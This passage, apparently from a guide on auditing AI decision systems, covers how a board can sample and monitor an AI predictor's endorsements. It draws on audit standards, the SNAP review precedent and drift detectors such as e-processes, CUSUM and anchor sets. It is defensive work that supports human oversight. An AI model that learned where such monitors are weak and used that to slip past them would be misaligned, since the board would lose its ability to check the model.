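A board may care less about the exact false endorsement rate than about whether it is below some limit. Suppose the true rate is *p* and the board reviews *n* endorsed decisions. The chance that it rejects none of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If that chance is 5% or less at the limit, a sample without rejections supports the claim with 95% confidence. The number of reviews must therefore be at least

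*n* = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*).

This is roughly 3/*p*, so each tenfold reduction in the limit takes ten times as many reviews. If the board finds *k* rejections, the exact upper limit is the value of *p* at which the chance of finding *k* or fewer would be 5%. The auditor can use the same rule to plan a sample that allows for one or two rejections:

| Claim about false endorsements | Reviews if none rejected | If one rejected | If two rejected |
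|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 |

A single rejection in 299 reviews raises the upper limit on the rejection rate from 1% to about 1.6%, and a second raises it to 2.1%. The freight company's board rejected 8 of 382 endorsed decisions, so the company can claim only that its rejection rate is below about 3.7%.

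The smallest sample, 299 reviews with no rejections allowed, is also the easiest to fail. Even if the actual false endorsement rate were 0.1%, a tenth of the claimed 1% limit, the sample would contain at least one rejection 26% of the time. A plan with 473 reviews that allows one rejection would fail 8% of the time, and one with 628 reviews that allows two would fail less than 3% of the time.

The last row of the table slightly overstates how many reviews a company this small needs. A false endorsement rate below 0.01% means fewer than ten wrong endorsements out of 96,000. Because the auditor never draws the same decision twice, roughly 25,000 reviews that find no wrong endorsements would be enough to show this, though that is still about a quarter of the company's endorsements.

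Mistaken verdicts also limit how low an error rate the reviews can establish. The director in the earlier example gave a mistaken verdict in 2.04% of single readings, which would produce about six mistaken rejections in 299 reviews of a perfect predictor. Taking the majority of three readings lowers the director's error rate to 0.12%, which is still too high to support a claim that the predictor's error rate is 0.1%. More reviews wouldn't help, because the number of mistaken rejections would grow in proportion. The board would need a more careful procedure, such as fully discussing every rejection and a random share of the approvals.

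### Tolerable and expected error rates

Financial auditors face a similar problem when they test a control, such as a rule that a manager must approve every payment. The US standard for auditors of public companies, PCAOB's *AS 2315*, requires them to set a tolerable rate, the highest rate of departures from the control they could accept without changing their assessment of it. The standard suggests 5% or less if auditors rely heavily on the sample, and 10% or more if other tests will contribute evidence. Auditors also consider the likely rate of departures and the acceptable risk of trusting the control too much.

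In the standard's example, the tolerable rate is 5%. If the auditor finds no departures in 60 items, they may conclude that the risk of a true rate above 5% is acceptably low. Two departures may be too many, although they are only 3.3% of the sample, because the 95% upper limit on the true rate is then about 10%.

The *Financial Audit Manual* of the US Congress's audit office (GAO, 2026) lists sample sizes for auditors. For a tolerable departure rate of 5% and 90% confidence, an auditor can test 45 items and accept no departures, 78 and accept one, or 158 and accept four. The best choice depends on the departure rate the auditor expects. If the true rate were 2%, the 45-item test would fail 60% of the time and the 158-item test about 21% of the time.

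GAO accepts 90% confidence because its auditors usually have other evidence about the same controls. When they test compliance with the law and the relevant controls don't work, they use 95% confidence and at least 58 items.

A tolerable rate of 5% would be too lenient for the freight company. A predictor that endorsed everything would meet it, because its false endorsement rate would be only 4.32%. PCAOB notes that a departure from a control doesn't necessarily lead to an error in the accounts, since a payment without a signature may still be correct. A false endorsement, however, is already a decision that the board objects to. The board should therefore base its limit on how much harm it is willing to accept, and set it below the 4.32% that a predictor could achieve by endorsing everything.

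If the company can't produce the records for a sampled decision, the auditor should normally count that decision as a rejection, as the PCAOB and GAO do with items that auditors can't test. Otherwise, losing files could improve the results of the company's systems.

GAO also tells auditors not to enlarge a failed sample and then judge the result by the ordinary table. Suppose the true departure rate is 5%, and an auditor who finds one departure in 45 items tests another 33 to try to pass the 78-item test. The chance of wrongly accepting the control rises from about 10% to 14%, because the control gets two chances to pass. An auditor who may want a second stage must plan it in advance and use limits that allow for it.

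### Hours and dollars

At ten minutes each, 400 reviews take about 67 hours. If the five directors split the work, each reviews 80 decisions, or about six a week, which takes 13 hours in total. If all five read every decision, the total rises to 333 hours, or 67 each. Splitting the work takes a fifth of the time, but it measures the verdict of a randomly chosen director rather than the board's vote. A compromise is to split most of the decisions and send a random share to the full board, which shows how much the two kinds of verdict differ.

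Preparing the files may take longer than reading them. Suppose a director's time costs $300 an hour, an employee's costs $60, and an employee needs half an hour to fill in the template from the original records. One director's review then costs $50 and the file costs $30, for a total of $80:

| Claim | Reviews | Directors' hours | Hours per director | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate within 2 points | 397 | 66 | 13 | $32,000 |
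| Approval rate within 1 point | 1,588 | 265 | 53 | $127,000 |
| False endorsements below 1% | 299 | 50 | 10 | $24,000 |
| False endorsements below 0.1% | 2,995 | 499 | 100 | $240,000 |
| False endorsements below 0.01% | 29,956 | 4,993 | 999 | $2.4 million |

The last three rows assume that the board rejects none of the sampled decisions. They also assume that the directors read as carefully at the end as at the beginning, which is unlikely if they do the work in a few long sittings. Anthropic's testers, for example, caught far fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts.

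Fatigue can invalidate a claim as well as slow the reviews. If tired directors notice only half of the decisions they would normally reject, 299 reviews without a rejection show only that the true rejection rate is below 2%. Supporting the 1% claim would then take 598 reviews. Reviewing six decisions a week is better than reviewing 80 in the last week of the quarter, and takes about the same amount of work.

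### When a judge saves human labels

An AI judge can sometimes reduce the number of human verdicts needed, but less often than its accuracy might suggest. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using human labels to estimate how often a language model answers correctly. People can check a sample of the answers directly, or their labels can be used to measure a second model's error rates as a judge and apply the Rogan-Gladen correction from the previous section.

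Choi and colleagues used 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and 1,000 from MMMU-Pro, a similar test with images. Because the correct answers were known, they could simulate human checking by revealing some of them.

For direct checking, the answers were sorted into strata by the model's stated confidence. GPT-5.5 answered 80.54% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, and 5,000 simulations of each sampling plan measured how closely the plan recovered that figure. With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points when every stratum got the same number of labels, 2.46 points under proportional allocation, and 2.41 points under Neyman's rule with the true variances. A simple random sample of the same size would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points. Equal allocation did worse than simple random sampling because most answers were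 in a few strata, and it used too many labels on the small ones.

For the second method, each of eight models judged the answers of the other seven, giving 56 pairs on each test. Let *θ* be the share of correct answers, *q*₁ the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and *q*₀ the share of wrong answers that it rejects. With *B* human labels and *M* AI judgments, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

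*A*/*B* + *D*/*M*.

The first term comes from uncertainty about the judge's error rates, and the second from uncertainty about how often it accepts an answer. If people label correct and wrong answers in the best proportions, and *p* is the share of all answers that the judge accepts, then

*A* = [*θ*√(*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)) + (1 − *θ*)√(*q*₀(1 − *q*₀))]² / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²

and

*D* = *p*(1 − *p*) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)².

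Direct random checking has a variance of *θ*(1 − *θ*)/*B*. The AI judge therefore reduces the number of human labels needed only if *A* is less than *θ*(1 − *θ*), even with unlimited free AI judgments. Only 6 of the 56 pairs on MMLU-Pro met this condition, and none did on MMMU-Pro.

Using an accurate judge model did not always reduce the number of human labels needed. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when it judged GPT-5.5's answers, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as direct checking. In the best pair, GPT-5.5 judged the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, was right 89% of the time, and would have saved about 31% of the labels. Like the agreement rate, accuracy can be high simply because most answers are correct.

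AI judgments also cost money. If a human label costs *c_H* and an AI judgment costs *c_J*, the cheapest mix that reaches a given variance costs an amount proportional to (√(*c_H* *A*) + √(*c_J* *D*))². Direct checking costs an amount proportional to *c_H* *θ*(1 − *θ*). Setting the two equal gives the break-even price of a human label:

*c_H* = *c_J* *D* / [√(*θ*(1 − *θ*)) − √*A*]².

The judge is cheaper if human labels cost more than the break-even price. The desired precision cancels out, so a more precise estimate makes both methods more expensive without changing which is cheaper. For the six pairs that saved labels, break-even prices ranged from about $0.09 to $21.55.

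A board review costs $80, which is more than any of those prices, so the cost of AI judgments would hardly matter to the freight company. But the predictor's error rates are too high for there to be a break-even price, because its *A* is about 0.072 and *θ*(1 − *θ*) is only 0.041. Choi and colleagues also leave out the cost of finding enough correct and wrong answers to label. The freight company would need about 1,390 random reviews to find 60 decisions that the board rejects.

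These results apply to the Rogan-Gladen method and to benchmark questions with known answers. They don't rule out savings from the weighted difference estimator, which needs fewer reviews even with the freight predictor. Like the Rogan-Gladen method, *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a small human-labelled set to estimate the judge's error rates, which it then builds into a pass-or-fail test of a model. Gao and colleagues instead use random human labels to correct the estimate directly, as the weighted difference estimator does. Their intervals remained valid even when every AI judge's relationship to the truth was reversed on about 8% of the items.

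### Choosing the size of the human subsample

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, provides a way to plan the second approach. The calculation starts from *n\**, the number of human ratings that a study would need without a judge. This often comes from a target for statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists. An AI judge then rates *N* items, and people rate a random *n* of them. If *R*² is the squared correlation between the human ratings and what the judge's ratings predict, Kim's variance formula gives

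*n* = (1 − *R*²) / (1/*n\** − *R*²/*N*).

Suppose a study would need 200 human ratings without any AI ratings (*n\** = 200), and *R*² is 0.70. With 2,000 AI ratings, it needs only 65 human ratings. With 400 AI ratings, it needs 93, which would fit a budget of 100. More AI ratings can't reduce the number of human ratings below *n\**(1 − *R*²), which is 60 here. With a weak judge, a small number of AI ratings already brings the human ratings needed close to this minimum, so adding more helps little. In a study that would need 100 human ratings without AI, doubling the AI ratings from 200 to 400 reduces the human ratings from 33 to 25 if *R*² is 0.8, but only from 95 to 92 if it is 0.1.

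The freight company's auditor might want an 80% chance of noticing if the approval rate were 93% instead of 95.68%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. This would take about 420 reviews without the predictor, by the standard formula for proportions. Using all 100,000 predictions, with the predictor's *R*² of 0.31, would reduce that to about 290.

Kim also considers a judge that works better on some kinds of item than on others. In one example, the judge rates two strata of 500 items each, with an *R*² of 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. The cheapest plan uses 33 human ratings in the first and 61 in the second, for a total of 94, while a badly divided sample needs 195 for the same precision. The savings over sampling both strata at the same rate are modest. They reached 12.9% when the judge's *R*² was 0.8 in one stratum and 0.1 in the other, and barely 2% when it was 0.6 and 0.3.

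The main danger is that a small pilot will overestimate *R*². If the freight company's auditor assumed an *R*² of 0.5, the plan would call for about 210 reviews instead of 290. Those 210 would be equivalent to only about 305 reviews without a predictor, well short of the 420 required. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low value or trying a range of values. The method also treats human ratings as the truth, so it doesn't allow for directors who contradict themselves.

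### Delegates as a middle level

A board that can't spare more time could train employees to judge decisions as it would. The predictor scores the whole log, these delegates judge a random sample, and the board judges a random part of that sample. The approval rate is then

average prediction over the log + average of (delegate's verdict − prediction) + average of (board's verdict − delegate's verdict).

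The delegates' sample supplies the second term and the board's supplies the third. On average, the second term removes the predictor's errors and the third removes the delegates' errors. The board's own errors remain in the result because no term corrects them.

The same approach works for the false endorsement rate. Suppose the delegates judge 2,000 endorsed decisions, of which the board would reject 40:

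| | Board would approve | Board would reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegates approve | 1,940 | 8 | 1,948 |
| Delegates reject | 20 | 32 | 52 |
| Total | 1,960 | 40 | 2,000 |

The delegates are right about 98.6% of these decisions, but they would report a false endorsement rate of 2.6% when the true rate is 2%. Having them judge 20,000 decisions would make their estimate more precise but would not correct this error. Choi and colleagues make a similar but more general point that an auditor who uses imperfect human labels to measure a judge's accuracy is really measuring the judge's agreement with the people who gave the labels.

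The board can correct this by judging 400 of the 2,000. Kim's formula applies here too, with the delegates replacing the judge. If the auditor draws the 400 at random and weights the delegates' verdicts by how well they predict the board's, the resulting estimate is about as precise as one from 650 board verdicts without delegates.

The auditor can do better by having the board judge all 52 decisions that the delegates rejected and a random 348 of the 1,948 that they approved. The board would reject 32 of the 52 and, on average, one or two of the 348, each of which represents 5.6 approved decisions. These 400 verdicts give an estimate about as precise as 1,030 verdicts on decisions drawn at random from the whole set. Reviewing only the 52 would lower the estimated rejection rate to 1.6%, because it would miss decisions that the delegates approved but the board would reject.

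In this example, using delegates saves the directors time but costs more money. Each delegate review costs $10 for ten minutes' work and $30 for the file, so 2,000 reviews cost $80,000. The board's 400 reviews add $20,000, bringing the total to $100,000. Asking the board directly for 1,030 verdicts would cost about $82,000 but take the directors 172 hours instead of 67. Delegates become cheaper if software can fill in the template reliably at low cost.

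Delegates and the predictor may also make the same mistakes, especially if both learned from the board's past verdicts. Choi and colleagues' correction for imperfect human labels assumes that the human's and the judge's errors are independent. Sending a random part of the delegates' sample to the board doesn't require that assumption.

### Food assistance as a precedent

The US government has for decades used two levels of human review in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households buy food. States decide who qualifies and how much each household receives. The Department of Agriculture, which oversees the program, reports that state staff review a random sample of about 50,000 cases a year nationwide, interviewing the participants and examining their circumstances (USDA, 2023). Federal reviewers then re-examine some of these cases.

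eCFR's *§ 275.11 Sampling* requires a state with at least 60,000 cases a month to review at least 2,400 of them a year, or as few as 1,020 if the state agrees not to challenge its error rate because of the sample size. The smallest states review 300. A state can't replace a sampled household. Under eCFR's *§ 275.3 Federal monitoring*, federal reviewers normally re-examine 400 of a large state's completed cases and 150 of a small state's. A state that disputes a federal finding can take the case to an arbitrator who had no direct part in the review.

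The federal results correct the state's whole sample. For overpayments, eCFR's *§ 275.23 Determination of State agency program performance* gives the formula

*y*′ = *y* + *b*(*X* − *x*).

Here *y* is the average overpayment that federal reviewers find in the re-examined cases, *x* is the state's average for the same cases, and *X* is the state's average for its full sample. The factor *b* measures how strongly the federal findings follow the state's. This is the weighted difference estimator, with the state's review in place of the predictor. Suppose the state finds an average overpayment of $20 in its full sample and $18 in the re-examined cases, where federal reviewers find $24. If *b* is 0.9, the corrected average is $25.80.

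The system has also shown how a middle level can fail. The agriculture department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) found that states had used consultants and error review committees to reduce the errors they reported. In Senate testimony, Harden described such methods in all eight states the inspectors visited and concluded that the process tended to understate the error rate. A departmental review then found problems with the data from 42 of 53 state agencies. According to USDA's *SNAP Payment Error Rates*, the department couldn't calculate a national rate for fiscal 2015. The system is still in use, and USDA (2026) reported a payment error rate of 10.62% for fiscal 2025.

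The formula can correct for honest differences between state and federal reviewers only if the federal reviewers can find the errors the state missed. They work partly from the state's review records, which may make it harder to find errors that the state has explained away. States also have a reason to report fewer errors, because they can owe money if their error rates stay too high. The freight company's delegates should therefore not report to the managers of the systems they audit, and the directors should judge from the original records without seeing the delegates' verdicts or notes.

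SNAP is only a partial precedent for the three-level design. It doesn't use a model to score every case. Its federal reviewers also apply written rules, whereas a board can reject a decision even if it broke no rule.

### Setting the budget

The PCAOB justifies sampling by comparing the cost of examining everything with the harm a wrong conclusion could cause. The same comparison can set the number of reviews. The board should pay for another review as long as it reduces the expected cost of undetected errors by more than the review costs.

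A simple model makes this concrete. Suppose there is a chance *P* that the predictor has a flaw, such as misreading a new insurance clause, that makes it wrongly endorse a share *q* of the decisions it endorses. The flaw will cost an amount *L* if nobody finds it, and the directors will recognize it from a single example. After *n* reviews, the expected cost of an undetected flaw is

*P* × *L* × (1 − *q*)^*n*,

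and the next review reduces it by that amount times *q*. If a review costs *c*, the best number of reviews is

*n* = ln(*P* *L* *q*/*c*) / −ln(1 − *q*).

Suppose the freight company faces a 25% chance of a flaw that affects 0.5% of endorsements. The flaw would affect 480 decisions a quarter and, at $1,000 each, cost $480,000. The expected loss without any reviews is $120,000, so the first review is worth $600. At $80 per review, the best number of reviews is about 402, close to what the directors offered. These would cost about $32,000 and reduce the expected loss to about $16,000. If all five directors read every decision, a review would cost $280 and the best number would fall to about 152.

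The board has to guess *P* and *L*, but doubling either one adds only about 138 reviews. The share of decisions affected matters more. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a flaw that affects only 0.01% of endorsements, or about ten decisions, but costs $1 million each time. The expected loss is $96,000, nearly as large as before, yet the first random review is worth only $9.60. A review costs $80, so the board would do better to spend the money reading every decision large enough to cause such a loss.

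## Detecting drift between predicted and real approval

Drift is a change over time in how well predicted approval matches real approval. A predictor that passed its audit in January can fail in June, so an auditor can detect drift only by continuing the spot checks. Suppose the freight company's board now reviews 30 randomly drawn endorsed decisions a week, or 390 a quarter, and the false endorsement rate has been steady at 2%. The auditor wants to notice quickly if the rate rises and then find out why.

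### Four changes that can look alike

The mix of decisions may have changed. Suppose damage claims make up 10% of the decisions the predictor endorses, and the board would reject 11% of those claims but only 1% of everything else. The false endorsement rate is then 0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2%. If a stormy winter raises that share to 30%, the rate becomes 0.3 × 11% + 0.7 × 1% = 4%, even though the predictor is as good as before on each kind of decision.

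The company's AI systems can also start behaving differently. The claims system might start offering customers credit toward future shipments instead of cash. If the board dislikes these offers and the predictor's training data contained none, false endorsements will rise even though the number of claims stays the same.

The predictor can change too, for example when a supplier updates the underlying model without notice or an employee edits its instructions. The principals can also change, as when a lawsuit makes the directors stricter or the shareholders replace two of them.

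Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, use "judge drift" for any loss of agreement between a fixed AI judge and the human policy it should follow. They stress that new kinds of cases can cause drift even when the judge doesn't change. This definition is sensible for raising an alarm, but the remedy depends on which of the four changes caused the drift.

The cause of drift can be hard to find when several changes overlap. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes three unrelated changes that Anthropic made to its coding tool in March and April 2026. One changed the model's reasoning effort, another had a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle, and the third told the model to be less wordy. Each affected a different part of the traffic on its own schedule, so according to Anthropic the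 combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. The underlying model had not changed. An auditor should therefore record every version of the predictor's instructions and settings as well as the version of its model.

If only one thing has changed, old decisions can help to identify it:

| What changed | Share of each stratum in the log | Predictor's verdicts on old decisions | Board's verdicts on old decisions |
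|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of decisions | Different | Same | Same |
| Conduct of the AI systems | Same | Same | Same |
| Predictor | Same | Different | Same |
| Principals | Same | Same | Different |

The auditor can identify a change in conduct only by ruling out the other three causes and reading the decisions that the board rejected. A change in the mix within a stratum can also look like a change in conduct, so the strata need to be fairly narrow.

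### Why repeating an ordinary test fails

An ordinary significance test is valid only if the auditor fixes the number of verdicts in advance and tests once. Testing after each new verdict, and raising an alarm whenever the p-value falls below 5%, produces too many false alarms. With a true rejection rate of 2%, this procedure would raise an alarm if the board rejected either of the first two decisions, because that happens only 4% of the time. It would also raise an alarm at a second rejection within the first 18 checks, or a third within the first 41. Each of these events is unlikely, but the chance that at least one of them happens is about 10%, twice the intended false-alarm rate.

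Medical researchers have known about this problem for decades. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, recount how McPherson explained it to doctors. Testing a trial's accumulating results ten times raises a 5% false-positive rate to nearly 20%. A researcher who plans ten tests can correct for this by using a threshold of 1.07% for each one. An audit with no planned end has no fixed number of tests, and *Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes that the false-positive rate of repeated testing can approach 100% as the data accumulate.

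### The e-process

An e-process is a running score of evidence that an auditor can inspect at any time without raising the false-alarm rate above a set limit. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains it as a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the board rejects at most 2% of endorsed decisions, reinvesting everything after each verdict. If the claim is true, the gambler can't expect to make money, so a large gain suggests that the claim is false.

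Let *y_i* be 1 if the board rejects the *i*-th checked decision and 0 if it approves. The score starts at *E*₀ = 1, and the auditor updates it after each verdict:

*E_i* = *E_{i−1}* × [1 + *s*(*y_i* − 0.02)].

Here *s* is the size of the bet. The auditor must choose it before seeing the verdict, and it must be between 0 and 50 so that the score can't become negative.

If the auditor wants to detect a rise to 4%, the best bet multiplies the score by how much likelier the verdict is at 4% than at 2%. A rejection is twice as likely, so it doubles the score. An approval multiplies the score by 0.96/0.98 ≈ 0.9796, which means that about 34 approvals cancel one rejection. If the true rate is 2%, the average multiplier is

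0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × 0.9796 = 1,

so the bet is fair. The mathematician Jean Ville showed in 1939 that the chance of such a score ever reaching 1/*α* is at most *α*. With an alarm threshold of 20, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts.

The auditor fixes the baseline, the bet and the threshold before the first check. After each week's spot checks, the auditor doubles the score for each rejection, multiplies it by 0.9796 for each approval, and raises an alarm if the score reaches 20. Five rejections in the first 27 checks would trigger an alarm.

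These multipliers are exact because the auditor chose both rates. In other settings, people have to estimate the probabilities. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) applies the same mathematics within a single task to stop an AI agent that seems to be failing. It learns the probabilities from past runs and uses other past runs to set the threshold, because Ville's guarantee doesn't cover errors in the estimates.

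### How long a doubling goes unnoticed

Suppose the false endorsement rate rises to 4% on the day monitoring begins. Each rejection adds 0.693 to the natural logarithm of the score, and each approval subtracts 0.0206. The average change per check is

0.04 × 0.693 − 0.96 × 0.0206 ≈ 0.0079.

The logarithm has to rise by ln 20 ≈ 3.0, which takes about 378 checks, or 13 weeks, on average. The alarm has roughly a one-in-ten chance of taking more than 26 weeks.

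In 13 weeks the predictor endorses about 96,000 decisions. The board would reject 3,840 of them, instead of the usual 1,920. If each extra mistake costs $1,000, the company loses about $1.9 million before the alarm. Doubling the checks to 60 a week would halve the delay and avoid about 930 of the extra mistakes. At $80 each, the added reviews would cost about $31,000 a quarter, which would be worthwhile if the board put the chance of such a rise in mistakes above about 3% in any quarter.

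Larger changes are much easier to detect. If the rate jumped to 10%, the same bet would raise an alarm after about 59 checks, or two weeks. If the rate rose only to 3%, it would take more than two years, because a bet designed for 4% barely grows at 3%. A smaller bet designed for 3% would still take about 45 weeks. An auditor who doesn't know how large a change to expect can divide the starting dollar among several bets and add up the results, as Ramdas and colleagues recommend. If the dollar is split evenly between two bets, the better one has to grow at most twice as much to raise an alarm.

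### CUSUM

The plain e-process detects drift slowly if the predictor works well at first. While the rate stays at 2%, the logarithm of the score falls by about 0.0063 per check. After a year at that rate, or 1,560 checks, the score would be around 0.00005. If the rate then rose to 4%, the score would take about 54 weeks to reach 20.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, solves this by forgetting good news. The statistician E. S. Page published the method in 1954 for quality control. If *L_n* is the multiplier for the latest verdict, the CUSUM score is

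*M_n* = *L_n* × max(*M_{n−1}*, 1).

Whenever the score is below 1, the next update starts from 1. Even after a year without drift, the detection delay is therefore at most about what it would be if monitoring had begun on the day of the change.

Restarting weakens the guarantee, because with endless fresh starts a false alarm will happen eventually. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, prove that a threshold of 1/*α* makes the average time to a false alarm at least 1/*α* checks. For a threshold of 20, the guaranteed average is only 20 checks, which is less than a week. But this bound is very cautious. With the freight company's numbers, the actual average is roughly 3,000 checks, or about two years, which a board can probably accept.

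Shin and colleagues also describe a way to keep the stricter guarantee. The auditor starts a new e-process at every check but gives each one a smaller starting stake, so that the stakes never total more than $1. The chance of ever raising a false alarm then stays below 5%, but detection gets slower the longer the predictor has been working well.

Both methods need a sensible baseline. In the earlier sample the board rejected 8 of 382 endorsed decisions, which is compatible with a true rate from 1.1% to 4.1%. If the rate had always been 3%, a monitor with a 2% baseline would probably raise an alarm eventually, even though nothing had changed. A better baseline is the highest rate the board will tolerate, because then an alarm always calls for action. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) makes a similar case for monitors that react to harmful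 changes and ignore benign ones.

### Confidence sequences

A board will also want to know the rate, and ordinary confidence intervals have the same problem as ordinary tests. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each verdict, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. To calculate it, the auditor runs an e-process against each possible rate and keeps the rates whose scores haven't reached 20.

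*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2027) compared ordinary intervals with a confidence sequence on 200 simulated streams of up to 3,000 items, checking both after every item. The ordinary intervals contained the true value at every check in 53.5% of the streams, and the confidence sequence did so in 99.5%. The confidence sequence was wider on average at the end.

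A confidence sequence's guarantee applies only to a stable rate. If the false endorsement rate doubles halfway through the year, the sequence combines verdicts from before and after the change, and may settle on a value that was never the true rate. The auditor should use the sequence to report a steady rate, and start a new one after any confirmed change.

### Anchor sets

An alarm on the spot checks doesn't show whether the business or the predictor has changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) addresses this question for companies that use a strong AI model to judge the quality of an AI product. The judge's supplier can update it without notice, so a drop in scores could mean either a worse product or a stricter judge.

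Li adds an anchor set, a fixed set of items with recorded human verdicts, and has the current judge rescore it at regular intervals. Changes in the product can't affect these items, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human verdicts shifts, the judge must have changed. A second e-process monitors this gap in both directions, since a judge can become more lenient or more strict.

The attribution rule compares the times of the two alarms. If the anchor alarm goes off first, or within a set number of items after the main alarm, the rule attributes the drift to the judge. If only the main alarm goes off, or the anchor alarm goes off later than that, the rule attributes the drift to the product. When both the judge and the product have changed, the rule still attributes the drift to the judge, because a changed judge makes the main alarm unreliable.

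Li tested this on two public datasets, one with ratings of AI assistants' answers and one with ratings of summaries. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, with a change after the first 300, and Li ran every condition 60 times. In one condition, the judge switched from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave slightly higher scores on most criteria. When the judge rescored one of 200 anchors at every fifth item, the rule attributed the drift to the judge in all 60 runs on the assistants' answers and in 50 of 60 on the summaries. It detected no drift in the other ten.

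When the judge's version changed, the rule never attributed the shift in scores to the product. This test was easy in one respect, because the main monitor responds only to falling scores and a more lenient judge raises them. Li's harder test kept the same judge model but gave it a stricter scoring prompt, alone or together with a real decline in the product. With a window of 300 items, the rule correctly attributed the shift to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on the assistants' answers and in all runs on the summaries.

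The number of anchors mattered a great deal. With 50 anchors and re-scoring only at every twentieth item, the method detected the version change in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. In another test, Li artificially lowered the judge's scores. The sparse anchors revealed this change too slowly, and the rule attributed the drop to the product in 48 of 60 runs on the assistants' answers. The rule never made this error with the larger anchor set.

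Using the same anchor scores, Li also followed a common industry practice and reran an ordinary z-test on a window of recent scores after each new one. This test raised a false alarm on 75% of streams without drift in the first dataset and 67% in the second, compared with 3% for the e-process. A calibrated method related to CUSUM kept false alarms low but detected the version change in only 8% of runs on the first dataset and 40% on the second.

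These experiments concern AI judges of text. The freight company is in a somewhat better position because its main alarm relies on the board's verdicts, which an update to the predictor can't corrupt. The auditor can also save the predictor's original verdicts on 200 old decisions and rerun them every night at almost no cost. If the predictor always gives the same answer to the same file, a single changed verdict proves that the predictor has changed. The auditor can then compare the new answers with the board's recorded verdicts to see whether they are better or worse. An e-process is necessary only if the predictor's answers vary at random.

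The anchors should include many decisions the board rejected. A random sample of 200 would contain only about nine, too few to show whether the predictor can still detect objectionable decisions. The company also has to keep the anchors out of the predictor's training data, for the same reason it keeps tuning and test verdicts apart.

### Drift in one corner of the business

Pooling all decisions can hide a local problem. Li simulated a decline in one topic on one criterion. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected it, whether the strong judge scored 10%, 20% or 30% of the items. Separate monitors for each topic detected it at the same sampling rates, though not in every run.

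The freight company could have a similar problem. Suppose customs decisions make up 5% of those the predictor endorses, and a new regulation raises their false endorsement rate from 2% to 20%. The overall rate rises only to 2.9%. At that rate, the score designed for 4% grows by less than 0.0001 per check. Random variation could still raise the score from 1 to 20, but the chance of that within a year is only about one in two.

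If the auditor instead divides the 30 weekly checks evenly among four strata, one of them customs, the customs score grows by about 0.12 per check. Four scores create four chances of a false alarm, so the threshold has to rise from 20 to 80 to keep the overall false-alarm limit at 5%. The customs score would still reach 80 after about 36 checks, or five weeks. A change that affects every department equally would take longer to detect this way, so it makes sense to run a pooled monitor alongside the four separate ones and share the false-alarm limit among all five. All five need random checks of confident endorsements, since Schultzberg's simulation showed how easily a company can miss a problem when it tests only the doubtful cases.

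### Changes in the principals

If the board has become stricter, the predictor will still match its old verdicts on the anchors, and an auditor following Li's rule would wrongly attribute the drift to the business. Li acknowledges that anchor labels go out of date when standards change, and recommends relabelling the anchors from time to time. The auditor should therefore ask the board to judge some of the anchors again, on a regular schedule and after any change in membership.

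Some verdicts will differ just because of label noise. In the earlier example, a director contradicted their own verdict on 4% of repeated cases. If the board judges 100 anchors again and contradicts itself on four, there is no reason to suspect a change. Noise alone would produce twelve or more contradictions less than one time in a thousand. If 11 of the 12 went from approval to rejection, the board has probably become stricter.

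Directors' memories of past cases can hide a real change in their judgment. A director who remembers approving a contract last spring may approve it again to be consistent, even if they would now reject a similar new contract. To reduce this effect, the auditor can space out the repeats and mix them with new decisions, as when measuring label noise, and change names and other details that don't affect the judgment. The auditor can also ask directors whether they recognize each case, then compare the recognized cases with the rest.

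A cleaner solution is to draw decisions the board has never seen from an old log. If the directors rejected 2% of a sample of endorsed decisions last year and now reject 5% of a fresh sample from the same log, their standards have probably changed, and they can't be repeating remembered answers. But this design needs many more verdicts because it compares rejection rates between two samples instead of verdicts on the same cases. Detecting a change from 2% to 5% with 80% probability would take about 590 verdicts from each period. The directors may also have learned since then how some of the old decisions turned out.

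New directors are easier to test because they have no earlier answers to remember. They can judge the anchors in their first week, and the auditor can compare their verdicts with those of the directors they replaced.

### Netflix's weekly review

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a large program of this kind at Netflix. An AI model writes short explanations of why a viewer might like a film or show, and AI judges decide whether each explanation is good enough to use. If a judge rejects one, the model revises it up to three times before the system drops it. During the tests, the judges assessed hundreds of thousands of explanations a week.

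Each week, Netflix draws about 300 explanations for human review. It divides the sample by whether the system used the explanation unchanged, used it after revision or dropped it. It also samples more heavily from newer titles, where the judges are most likely to make mistakes. At least three trained raters label each explanation, and Netflix treats the majority label as the truth.

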